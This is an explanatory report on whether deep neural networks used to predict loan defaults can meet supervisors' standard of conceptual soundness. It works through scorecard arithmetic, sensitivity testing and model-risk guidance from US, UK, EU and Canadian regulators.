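# Conceptual soundness in credit models, and whether deep neural networks can meet it

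## What is a credit model, and who has to be convinced that it works?

A credit model is a formula that uses what a lender knows about a borrower to estimate the risk that the borrower will not repay. The traditional kind fits on one page, and a loan officer can work through it by hand. A deep neural network does the same job with thousands of numerical weights that nobody chose individually. Bank supervisors expect both kinds to predict well and to be conceptually sound, which means that the model is well designed and built, with evidence to support its methods, assumptions, data and variables. It is not obvious that a deep neural network can meet this standard, or how a lender would show that it does.

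A credit model usually predicts whether a yes-or-no event will happen within a fixed period. Many lenders count a borrower as a defaulter once a payment is 90 days overdue. FICO, the best-known American credit score, ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind in the 24 months after scoring, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter in the credit-card manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the three main US bank supervisors. Lenders differ in how they define a bad account, and their customers differ even more. In *PaMIR* (2026), Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues collected 19 public default datasets, in which the share of defaulters ranged from 3.2 percent in a set of Taiwanese companies to 40.9 percent at a European peer-to-peer lender.

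The data come mostly from the credit report, where lenders record balances, types of credit and payment history, and from the application form, where the borrower states income, job and housing. The bank adds its own account records for existing customers. A developer may start with hundreds of characteristics from these sources and keep far fewer. The FDIC's rule of thumb for building a model is a sample of at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have behaved, so the developer has to guess, a step called reject inference.

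### A scorecard with three features

A scorecard adds up points for each characteristic of an applicant. The points usually come from a logistic regression, which works in log-odds. If p is the probability of default, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 10 percent means odds of 0.10/0.90, or one default for every nine repayments. In an example from *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), information about an applicant's revolving debt raises the estimated probability of default from 10 to 20 percent. This multiplies the odds by 2.25 and adds 0.81 to the log-odds.

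Logistic regression treats the log-odds as a weighted sum of the features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here the x's describe the applicant. The developer estimates b and the w's from past loans, choosing the values that make the recorded defaults and repayments most probable. In the simplest version, each x equals 1 if the applicant falls in a particular band of one feature and 0 otherwise. The weights below are invented, but they are laid out as in a real scorecard.

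| Feature | Band | Change in log-odds of default | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | everyone | −3.00 | 600 |
| Payments 30–59 days late | none | 0 | 0 |
| | one | +0.69 | −20 |
| | two or more | +1.39 | −40 |
| Share of card limit in use | under 30% | 0 | 0 |
| | 30–70% | +0.35 | −10 |
| | over 70% | +1.04 | −30 |
| Monthly income | under $3,000 | +0.35 | −10 |
| | $3,000–7,000 | 0 | 0 |
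| | over $7,000 | −0.17 | +5 |

An applicant with one late payment, half of the card limit in use and an income of $2,500 a month has log-odds of default of −3.00 + 0.69 + 0.35 + 0.35 = −1.61. The odds are e^(−1.61), or 0.20, which is one default for every five repayments. The probability of default is 0.20/1.20, about 17 percent. In points, the applicant scores 600 − 20 − 10 − 10 = 560.

The points are the log-odds, rescaled and with the sign reversed so that a higher score is better. Every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) also uses 20 points to double the odds in two scorecards built on a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. In a published extract, a borrower with no payments 30 to 59 days late gains 8 points, a borrower with one loses 13, and a borrower with two or more loses 29. Going from none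 to one therefore lowers the score by 21 points, which slightly more than halves the odds of repayment.

A reader can trace how each input affects the prediction of such a model. One row of the table, for example, shows the effect of a late payment. Without it, the applicant above would have 580 points and a default probability of 9 percent instead of 17. For somebody who starts at 600, one late payment raises the probability from about 5 to 9 percent. The change in probability differs between the two people, but the log-odds change by 0.69 for both.

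### From score to decision

In underwriting, a lender decides whether an applicant is creditworthy and should get a loan. The simplest way to use a score in this decision is to set a cut-off. Suppose a loan earns $150 when the borrower repays and costs $1,500 when the borrower defaults. Ten repayments then pay for one default, so the lender breaks even at default odds of 0.10, which is 580 points on this scorecard. With the cut-off at 580, the lender refuses the applicant with 560 points.

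Instead of refusing the applicant, the lender can charge more for the loan. If it earns $300 on each good loan, it also breaks even at odds of 0.20. A smaller credit limit also helps, because it reduces the loss from a default. Some banks send scores near the cut-off to a human reviewer, or combine two scores and look more closely at people who pass one and fail the other.

This arithmetic requires correct probabilities, not just a correct ranking. In an example from the FDIC chapter, a credit bureau's chart predicts one bad account in 20 at a certain score, but the bank sees five in 20. The score may still rank customers correctly, but a bank that set its prices by the chart would lose money. Calibration adjusts predicted default rates to match actual ones.

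### Boosted trees and deep networks

Two newer kinds of model keep the output of a scorecard, a probability of default, and change what happens before it.

A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether they have paid late and, if so, whether they are using more than 70 percent of their card limit. Each end point has a number. Gradient-boosted trees add up the numbers from many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. One standard configuration in the software of Liashkov and colleagues has 400 trees with up to six tests in a row. Each tree can have 64 end points, so the model can contain 25,600 numbers, compared with ten in the scorecard above. Combining tests in one tree also lets the effect of one feature depend on another. For example, a late payment can affect the score a lot for a borrower whose cards are nearly full and hardly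 at all for another borrower.

A deep neural network passes its inputs through several layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of all the values from the layer before, applies a nonlinear function (for example, replacing negative values with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer is again a weighted sum that gives the log-odds, so the final step has the same form as logistic regression, but its inputs are mixtures of mixtures of the original variables, such as income or late payments. A modest network with 20 inputs and two layers of 64 units has 5,569 weights, compared with 21 for a logistic regression on the same inputs.

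Poretschkin describes the change in terms of what the data determine. In logistic regression, the developer fixes the form of the model and the data determine the weights. In a tree, the data also determine the structure, meaning which tests come where. In a deep network, they determine even the quantities from which the model calculates its answer.

The usual measure for comparing such models is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two defaulters had predicted risks of 17 and 5 percent, and three people who repaid had 3, 4 and 9 percent. The defaulter has the higher predicted risk in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a person who repaid, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Some lenders report the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1, or 0.67 here. Poretschkin's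 two scorecards both reached an AUC of about 0.85. In a harder setting in *PaMIR*, where few outcomes are known and they arrive late, a logistic regression averaged 0.72 over six datasets. According to the survey of earlier work in *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026), boosted trees usually rank borrowers better than both linear models and plain neural networks on tabular credit data.

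AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, so it would not change if every predicted risk were five times too low, as in the FDIC's example.

### Who has to be convinced

The developer builds the model and makes most of the choices in it, including the definition of default, the sample, the features and the type of formula. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that model development "is not purely a technical exercise". A developer needs to know how the data was produced, because high accuracy on past loans can be an artefact of the records. Many public credit datasets contain columns filled in after the loan went bad, such as the amount recovered. A model that uses these columns looks accurate on past loans but would be useless on the day of the application, when they are still empty.

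Credit data can also mislead a model in ways that are harder to see. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, point out that the default rate in existing credit datasets does not always rise with the number of missed payments. They suggest this happens because collection agencies press delinquent customers hard, and because people with bad records seldom get credit and so seldom appear in the sample. A flexible model can learn this pattern and treat an obviously risky applicant as safe. Testing it on loans held back from the same dataset will not expose the mistake, because those loans show the same pattern.

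The independent validator is usually a colleague or consultant who had no part in building the model. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) said this person should have no "stake in whether a model is determined to be valid". The 2026 version that replaced it keeps the idea that objective experts should challenge a model and have the standing to get it changed. Validators need documentation that lets them follow the developer's reasoning and look for the conditions under which it would fail. Their main problem is that the outcome of a loan arrives months or years after the decision, so the latest evidence always describes an earlier economy. If those were good years, the estimates of loss may be too low. In a recession, people short of money may pay their secured debts first and their credit card last, a pattern that barely shows in data from a boom.

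It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Disentangling Liquidity-Constrained from Strategic Default* (2026) compares several models on loans from 2000 to 2012. The flexible models, including a deep network, became only modestly worse in the financial crisis and still performed much better than the simpler statistical models. This is encouraging, but a validator with ten years of data and no crisis in it cannot run the same comparison.

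Examiners, who inspect a lender on behalf of a supervisory agency, sample the bank's own validation and judge whether its managers understand the model's strengths and weaknesses. In the FDIC's words, "Examiners do not validate models". An examiner can easily check that late payment becomes more common as scores get worse, but this does not show whether the bank knows where the model stops working. A scorecard built on customers with good credit may have a good record and still mislead a bank that starts to lend to people with poor credit. To judge that risk, the examiner needs the bank to explain why the model works, in terms that somebody outside the modelling team can follow.

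The borrower sees only the decision. A model's accuracy is measured across thousands of applicants and offers little to any one of them. Five of every six people like the applicant with 560 points would have repaid, but all six fall below the cut-off of 580. It is more useful for a refused borrower to know which facts counted and whether they were true. The FDIC describes how an error can arise when a lender does not report a card's limit to the credit bureau, because a scoring model may then use the highest past balance as the limit. Somebody who owes $1,000 on a card with a $4,000 limit is using 25 percent of it, but if the highest past balance was $1,250, the model calculates 80 percent. On the scorecard above, that error lowers the score by 30 points, enough to push a 600-point applicant below the cut-off. US law gives refused applicants a right to the specific main reasons for the decision,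 which the lender provides in an adverse action notice.

### Guidance and law

The borrower's right to reasons differs in legal standing from the supervisors' wish for a sound model, because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements the Act. Both bind lenders. Under the official commentary, which the Federal Reserve reproduces in its regulatory service, they apply to all methods of credit evaluation, whether a person or a scoring system judges the application. A lender that replaces a scorecard with a neural network must therefore still comply with them.

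Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. Guidance on it describes what supervisors consider good practice. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), a rule that binds the Federal Reserve itself, states that guidance "does not have the force and effect of law" and bars examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from it. The 2026 guidance on models repeats the point, and the supervisors who issued it expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

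The two also change in different ways. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a bulletin withdrawing its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. That month the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also amended Regulation B, partly to remove the test for unintended discriminatory effects. The law firm Cooley reports in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) that the bureau had proposed the change the previous November and that it took effect only on 21 July.

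Although the 2026 guidance is not binding, banks cannot ignore model risk. In a footnote, the regulators reserve the right to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor management of model risk. Under the 2021 rule, examiners may also criticise specific practices that could damage the bank's finances or harm consumers, even if no law has been broken. So if a bank cannot explain its credit model's behaviour, the examiner has to name the harm that could follow, rather than just cite the paragraph on conceptual soundness.

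## What do US bank supervisors mean by conceptual soundness?

US supervisors have defined conceptual soundness twice. In April 2011 they described it in five paragraphs, with a long list of evidence that a bank should be able to produce. In April 2026 they replaced those paragraphs with three sentences, one of which allows for models whose theory is hard to evaluate. A deep neural network is easier to defend under the newer definition, but supervisors now say much less about what a good defence would contain.

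### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve issued the older text as SR 11-7, and the OCC as Bulletin 2011-12. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, and the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) is the same text with technical changes. The guidance covers every kind of model a bank uses, including those that value securities or estimate how much capital the bank needs, which is probably why its wording is so general.

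The supervisors recommended "effective challenge" to guard against both wrong and misused models. They meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. These people need the competence to understand the model, enough influence to be heard, and an incentive to challenge it, which is weaker if, for example, their bonuses depend on how soon the model goes into use.

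Much of this challenge happens during validation, which has three parts in the 2011 text. Evaluating conceptual soundness means examining how the developer designed and built the model. Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as intended once the bank is using it, partly by comparing it with other models. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what borrowers did, for example in a period whose data the developer did not use. A bank can run outcomes analysis on old loans before it adopts a new credit model. But until the first loans made with the model have been repaid or have defaulted, the bank depends heavily on the evidence for the design.

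The supervisors wanted that evidence to cover "all model choices", including the theory, assumptions, data and specific calculations. The developer's judgements should agree with published research and sound industry practice. The validator should compare the model with alternatives, analyse how the assumptions and the choice of variables affect the output, and check that the data are reasonably representative of the bank's portfolio or market. The check on the data is especially important when they come from outside the bank or the model is used for new products.

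The developer of the three-feature scorecard in the previous section could do all this in a few pages. The developer would need to justify the bands for card use, perhaps with a chart of default rates at each level of use, and explain why the model includes income. The developer would also fit at least one other kind of model to the same loans and explain why logistic regression was the better choice.

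The developer of a deep network can document its inputs, number of layers and training procedure, and the reasons for each. But nobody chose the individual weights, so this evidence shows how the network was built and reveals little about how it treats a borrower. It is also unclear what would count as the network's theory. The supervisors defined a model as a method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories", and the word "or" suggests that statistical theory might be enough. In that case, the published research on training networks could supply it. If "theory" means an account of why some borrowers default and others do not, a network comes without one, and the developer has to work it out afterwards from the network's behaviour. The second reading fits the purpose of the documentation better, because the documents are supposed to convey a model's limitations,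 and a bank cannot learn from research on training methods which of its customers the model misjudges.

### Testing a model by changing its inputs

The 2011 text is more concrete about sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's inputs to see how its output changes. Where it suits the model, the FDIC version recommends checking that small changes in inputs produce changes in output "within an expected range". An unexpectedly large change can mean the model is unstable. Validators can also change several inputs at once to look for unexpected interactions, especially complex ones that are "not intuitively clear".

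The table below shows why it helps to change more than one input. The first column of figures comes from the scorecard in the previous section, for an applicant with a middle income. The second comes from an invented network that matches the scorecard in the first three rows.

| Applicant | Probability of default, scorecard | Probability of default, network |
|---|---|---|
| No late payment, under 30% of card limit in use | 4.7% | 4.7% |
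| One late payment, under 30% in use | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| No late payment, over 70% in use | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| One late payment, over 70% in use | 21.9% | 10.9% |

A validator who starts from the first applicant and changes one input at a time sees nothing wrong with the network, because a late payment and a nearly full card each raise the estimated risk. But the last row shows that when the card is nearly full, a late payment lowers the estimated risk from 12.3 to 10.9 percent. In log-odds, the late payment alone adds 0.69 and the nearly full card alone adds 1.04, but together they add only 0.90 instead of 1.73. The difference of −0.83 is the interaction. In this scorecard the interaction is always zero, because the points are added together.

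A network with 20 inputs has 190 pairs to test, and the result for any pair can depend on the other 18 inputs, so a validator can only sample the network's interactions, not list them all. The 2011 text does not require a complete list. It also does not prescribe a single response to a bad result. Management might change the model, rely on it less, limit its use or develop a new approach. The bank should reject the model only when its deficiencies are too severe to fix within the model's framework.

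The supervisors did not explain who sets the "expected range". In the example, the validator must already know from lending experience that late payments are a bad sign.

### Questions about AI in 2021

The 2011 guidance does not mention machine learning. On 29 March 2021, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the National Credit Union Administration and the three bank supervisors issued a request for information asking the industry how it used AI, including for credit underwriting, how it controlled it, and what made it hard to develop, adopt and manage (RegReport, *Agencies' RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention, underwriting*, 2021).

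In *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*, the trade publication Risk.net reported that some banks feared the request could lead to new rules and hold back promising methods, including in credit decisions, because the techniques behind them "can defy easy explainability". When the supervisors rewrote their general guidance on models in 2026, they loosened it.

In August 2021, the OCC published *Model Risk Management*, a booklet for its examiners that reprints the 2011 guidance in boxes and adds commentary between them. In the commentary, the OCC acknowledges that conceptual soundness may be hard to evaluate in some complex models, such as those that use AI, because their theory and logic "may not be transparent".

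The OCC concluded that how explainable such a model must be depends on what it is for and how much risk that use involves, not that banks should avoid these models altogether. Using AI to refuse somebody a loan calls for a better explanation than using it to run a chatbot. For significant decisions such as credit underwriting, the OCC says a bank should have a "thorough understanding of how the model arrived at its conclusions" and should have validated that the model is operating as intended.

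This is the most direct statement in any of these texts about a deep network that decides on loans. The standard is demanding, but a bank can try to meet it after training by studying what the network does, even if the developer started with no theory of default. The OCC did not define "thorough" or name a method that would be good enough. Examiners were to ask management which approaches the bank had explored, what limitations it had found and which other controls made up for them. They were also to determine whether the bank's validators had checked that a model "reflects sound theory and business practice".

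The booklet gives the risk of bias as a second reason for understanding a model. Variables that are harmless on their own can combine to put a protected group at a disadvantage, and management that does not understand a complex model may not find the source of the bias. Testing each variable by itself would miss this, just as it misses the odd treatment of late payments in the table above.

### The guidance of April 2026

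On 17 April 2026 the three supervisors jointly issued new guidance, known as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The Federal Reserve withdrew SR 11-7 and a 2021 letter on models that detect money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew four documents: the agency's copy of the 2011 guidance, the examiners' booklet, a bulletin on money-laundering models and the 1997 bulletin *Credit Scoring Models: Examination Guidance*. Of these, only the 1997 bulletin was devoted to credit scoring, with an appendix on the safety, soundness and compliance issues that scoring raises. The new guidance has no passage on credit scoring and does not repeat the booklet's requirement for a thorough understanding of underwriting models.

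Under the Federal Reserve's new definition, validating conceptual soundness involves "assessing and documenting model design", construction and developmental testing. Design includes the key modelling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgements and data selection. The Federal Reserve adds that evaluating the theoretical construction may be important for some models, but that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. This is the part of the definition that matters most for deep networks. The Federal Reserve also recommends critical analysis of the quality and extent of the developer's evidence.

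Several other parts of the guidance changed as well.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | A complex quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory |
| Support for the developer's judgement | Published research and sound industry practice | No outside standard |
| Sensitivity analysis | Advisable where it suits the model | No mention |
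| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Use before validation | Acceptable if validation is not feasible, for example because data are scarce | Acceptable in some other cases too, such as an urgent business need |
| Model risk | Potential for adverse consequences | Potential for adverse financial consequences |

In 2011 the supervisors mostly wrote about what banks "should" do, but by 2026 they had mostly switched to describing what "sound practice" involves. The 2026 guidance no longer has a paragraph recommending sensitivity analysis that a validator could cite when insisting on one. A bank can still run a sensitivity analysis as part of its developmental testing, and it would be odd to validate a deep network without one.

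The 2026 text keeps effective challenge but places less weight on where the challengers work in the organisation, because the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous the review is. This probably helps banks where the few people who understand deep networks all work in the same department, but it also makes it easier for colleagues to approve each other's models.

The sentence about interpretability and benchmarking allows a validator to study a neural network's behaviour when the network has no underlying theory to evaluate. If the bank had to evaluate a theory anyway, the validator could only reject the model or pretend that it had one. But the supervisors wrote only that these other assessments may be more practical. They did not say that either is sufficient, which models they had in mind, or what a good result looks like.

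Benchmarking seems the weaker of the two. It compares a model's results with those of another model, such as a credit bureau score or a set of boosted trees that the bank fitted to the same loans. In 2011 the supervisors treated it mainly as part of ongoing monitoring, and they warned that a close match could give a bank a "false degree of comfort". For example, the previous section described datasets in which the default rate does not always rise with the number of missed payments. A deep network and boosted trees could both learn this pattern, agree closely and both be wrong about the next applicant. A simple scorecard would be a more useful benchmark because the validator could examine the borrowers on whom it disagrees with the network, although the disagreement would not show which model is right.

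Interpretability measures describe which inputs drive a model's output, and how. They come closer to what the OCC wanted in 2021, but their value depends on whether the description is accurate. The 2026 text does not specify a measure or a test of accuracy.

### Which banks, and with what force

The supervisors aimed the 2026 guidance mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The 2011 guidance applied much more widely. The Federal Reserve applied it to all the banks it supervised, with allowances for size and complexity, and the FDIC generally left out only those with less than $1 billion. Under the 2026 text, a smaller bank may still need the guidance if its models are numerous and complex, or if it does things that a traditional community bank does not. An online lender with $5 billion in assets that uses a deep network in every lending decision would seem to fit that description.

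Because the guidance is not binding, an examiner cannot criticise a bank, whatever its size, merely because it has no document on the theory behind its network. But suppose a bank doubles its lending to people close to their credit card limits, relies on a network that nobody tested on such people, and loses a lot of money. An examiner could reasonably call that an unsafe practice, which supervisors can still act against, and the missing document would be part of the evidence. If a bank's network leaves it unable to give refused applicants the specific reasons, the bank has a legal problem regardless of the guidance.

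The OCC has also revised its policies on when examiners should raise a formal concern and when that should lead to enforcement. It aims to concentrate on issues that materially affect a bank's safety, soundness or compliance with the law, according to a release reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. It may also take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices that would not lead to a similar response at a community bank. But Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that raised the threshold for criticizing banks, because they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

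### Where deep credit networks fall

In a footnote to the 2026 guidance, the supervisors say its principles apply to traditional statistical models and to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. They exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving". They define neither term, but generative AI usually means models that produce new content, such as text or images, and agentic AI means systems that take actions towards a goal with some independence.

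The guidance therefore covers a conventional deep credit network, which takes facts about an applicant and returns a probability of default. The network produces no text and takes no action, even if the bank's software automatically refuses applicants who miss a cut-off. The guidance covers boosted trees for the same reason. It also covers scorecards. Although the guidance excludes simple arithmetic and a finished scorecard only adds up points, those points are based on statistical theory.

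It is harder to tell whether the guidance covers transformers, which are deep networks in which each item of a sequence, such as a word or a card payment, can affect how the network represents the others. Chatbots are built on transformers, but a transformer need not be generative. A transformer that a bank trains on past loans to estimate a customer's probability of default from their account history does the same job as the conventional network, so the guidance should apply to it.

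The difficult case is a transformer that learns in two stages. It first learns to predict the next transaction in millions of account histories, and the bank then adapts it to predict default. After the first stage it could generate plausible account histories, so it is technically generative. After the second stage, the bank uses it only to produce a number. The guidance probably applies, because under the guidance a model is something that turns data into quantitative estimates, and the bank uses the transformer this way. A bank could argue the opposite, and no definition in the guidance settles the matter.

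A large language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and writes a recommendation is generative, so the guidance does not cover it. If the model only extracts the applicant's income, which the bank then enters into a scorecard, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model. The scorecard's validator still has to check whether the income figures are right, because input quality is part of a model's risk. The guidance likewise still covers a conventional neural network when an AI agent collects the documents and runs the network.

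Under the footnote, a bank should still use its own risk management and governance practices to decide which controls a system excluded from the guidance needs. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves. The result is strange for credit, because the supervisors' principles cover a small network with 20 inputs but not a language model that makes the same decision and is much harder to understand.

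The OCC has since filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners, issued on 4 November 2026 in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call AI. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses. In a footnote, the OCC confirms that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is more applicable to generative and agentic models. Under the framework, a bank may classify a system's risk by the possible consequences of its failure, how much agency the bank has handed over and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. On that basis, a language model that approves loans on its own would rank as high risk.

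The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no new expectations for banks and leaves their legal obligations unchanged. Under the framework, explainability is one of several factors a bank may consider when it assesses a use of AI, and some principles of model risk management "may be instructive". A bank with a generative credit model therefore has even less guidance than one with a conventional network. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to AI in finance from that of the federal agencies.

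The supervisors may still say more. In April the OCC announced that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, particularly banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by late November 2026.

### No mention of monotonicity

Neither the 2011 nor the 2026 passage on conceptual soundness requires a feature to affect the score in a particular direction. Many people in the industry nonetheless take conceptual soundness to mean that each feature must push the score in a sensible direction. Neither passage mentions monotonicity, though a monotonicity constraint is a common way to ensure this. Under such a constraint, for example, the estimated risk can never fall as the number of missed payments rises.

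The 2011 text comes close in two places. The first is its advice to check that changes in output stay within an expected range, since most lenders would expect more missed payments to mean more risk. The second is its statement that, in outcomes analysis, experts may "check the intuition behind the outcomes and confirm that the results make sense". The OCC's booklet arguably comes closer still, because it refers to sound theory and business practice. In 2026 the supervisors kept only a general recommendation to review whether the results of outcomes analysis are reasonable and appropriate.

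A bank can therefore use a non-monotonic model under either definition if it has evidence that the underlying relationship is non-monotonic. A validator can also object to a network that scores borrowers higher for paying late, because the developer has to support the design with evidence and will struggle to find evidence that late payment lowers risk.

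## What do supervisors in other countries ask for?

US supervisors let each bank decide whether a feature should raise or lower a score. European Union law goes further for banks that calculate their own capital requirements, which must produce risk estimates that are "plausible and intuitive". British and Canadian supervisors ask for conceptual soundness, as US supervisors do, and also mention explainability, which is roughly how well people can understand a model's workings or results. None of these standards rules out a deep network, at least on paper.

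Much of this material concerns how much capital, or money of its own, a bank must have to absorb losses. A bank can calculate this amount from standard risk weights or from its own estimates, including each borrower's probability of default. If it uses its own estimates, its supervisor must first approve the model, because a model that underestimates these probabilities leaves the bank with too little capital.

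### The United Kingdom

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) on 17 May 2023, and it took effect a year later. SS1/23 applies only to banks with permission to use their own capital models, but those banks must follow it for all their models, including those used to decide on loans.

The PRA defines a model in nearly the same words as US supervisors did in 2011, and it too wants validators to review a model's "suitability and conceptual soundness". It expects banks to check that a model's assumptions are valid in the business context of the decision, so a validator has grounds to object if a network treats a late payment as a sign of lower risk.

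The PRA is more explicit about explainability. It expects a model to carry more risk if people find it "difficult to understand or explain in non-technical terms", or struggle to anticipate its output from its input. A bank grades each model by complexity and by importance to the business, and the grade determines how thoroughly validators examine it. When the bank grades the complexity of a newer technique, it may take explainability into account. A deep network that decides on most of a bank's loans would probably get a high grade for both complexity and importance. It could still pass, but the bank would have more work to do. The board of directors must also understand the capabilities and limitations of the most important models, which is difficult if the developers are unsure of them.

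In April 2026 the PRA added that these expectations "are not conditions for internal model approval" (*Appendices to LIAF01/26*, 2026). It has also been asking banks whether SS1/23 is enough for AI, and discussed the subject with 21 firms in October 2025 (PRA, 2025). Breeden and Woods, two deputy governors of the Bank of England, wrote to the Chancellor that most participants in a separate series of AI roundtables saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

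### Capital models in the European Union

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. The ECB (2025) uses the term for models that have many parameters, can represent highly non-linear functions or need large amounts of data, and explicitly excludes logistic regression. The section therefore covers deep networks but not ordinary scorecards, which use logistic regression.

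The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, which is binding, requires risk estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". It does not say that each feature must push the estimate in a particular direction. The ECB comes closer to that, because it expects banks to ensure the "economic rationale" of a machine-learning model and of its individual risk drivers, and to consult business staff about them. It expects more justification when a model has many drivers.

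If the link between inputs and output is not straightforward, the ECB expects the bank to use explanation tools to support the plausibility of its estimates. These should show how each driver relates to the output across all predictions, and how much the key drivers contributed to each single prediction. A bank needs both kinds of explanation. In the invented network from the previous section, a late payment raises the estimated risk by 4.3 percentage points for people who use little of their card limit, but lowers it by 1.4 points for people whose cards are nearly full. Suppose four in five applicants belong to the first group and the rest to the second. A late payment then raises the average estimate by 3.2 percentage points, and a chart of the average looks sensible. Only explanations of single predictions would give the bank a chance to notice that the effect is reversed for the other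 fifth.

The ECB wants explanations to be "robust, accurate and actionable", where actionable means that staff could use them, for example to overrule a rating. Validators should also review the tools that produce the explanations at least once a year, and the bank should document the tools' weaknesses. If staff overrule a model very often, the ECB takes this as a strong sign of a problem with the model's design, especially its complexity.

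The ECB expects banks to avoid "unnecessarily complex modelling approaches" and to weigh a model's complexity against the gain in performance. Banks can also count other benefits, such as more efficient decisions, so they do not have to justify a neural network by its accuracy alone.

Two Dutch supervisors pointed out in 2024 that AI can produce unintuitive results that turn out to be better estimates than those of traditional models. A bank that strictly required results to be intuitive would reject these estimates. But the requirement can also catch mistakes that are hidden by a model's accuracy on past loans, such as the misleading pattern in missed payments that Chen and Ye describe. Asking for an explanation before accepting or rejecting an unintuitive result seems a reasonable compromise, provided the explanation can be tested and found wrong.

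The guide covers only capital models, but these also affect lending. Under a rule known as the use test, a bank's internal ratings must play a part in its credit approval and risk management. A bank that uses a network for capital and a simpler method for lending has to justify the difference.

The ECB revised the guide in June 2026 to remove its content on credit conversion factors, estimates of how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw before defaulting. According to *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*, by the consultancy Management Solutions, the expectations about machine learning stayed in place. In a press release that month, the ECB (2026) stressed that its guides are not binding, although the regulation behind this guide is.

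In August 2023, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical standards for banks across the EU, published a report on machine learning in capital models. According to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), the EBA points to a trade-off between explainability and performance, and a possible first step is for banks to avoid unnecessary complexity. The report follows up on a consultation and creates no new rules, but the models it discusses must still meet the legal requirement for plausible and intuitive estimates.

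### The EU AI Act

A lender that applies standard risk weights and uses its network only for loan decisions falls outside the ECB's guide, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 still applies to it. The Act classifies as high-risk any AI system intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals or establish their credit score, except for systems that detect financial fraud. This category includes a deep network that scores consumers, but not one that scores only companies.

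The Act allows high-risk systems but imposes duties that include risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. The system must also be transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output. The Act does not prescribe the direction of any feature's effect. The duties may also apply to capital models, because the use test ties those models to lending. The ECB mentions this possibility in a footnote.

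The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A lender should check the Act's current text before relying on the later date.

### Canada

Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published the final version of *Guideline E-23* on 11 September 2025, according to the law firm Blakes. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. The 2017 version applied only to deposit-takers.

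OSFI wants an independent reviewer to assess every model's "conceptual soundness and performance", with more effort spent on riskier models. Explainability appears at almost every stage. The model's owner considers how much explainability the model's use requires, the developer follows a standard for it, and the reviewer confirms that outputs are "appropriately explainable". The appropriate level may depend on the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. A bank may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has other safeguards or can justify using the model anyway.

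OSFI warns that AI models "can easily mirror unwarranted data relationships", and reviewers may examine whether outcomes are reasonable. OSFI does not explicitly ask for intuitive feature effects or for proof that a complex model outperforms a simple one.

These requirements also apply to a network that a bank buys from a vendor. Institutions had asked OSFI how to govern other companies' "black box" models, and Munipalle replied in the letter published with *Guideline E-23* that OSFI had made no exceptions for such models.

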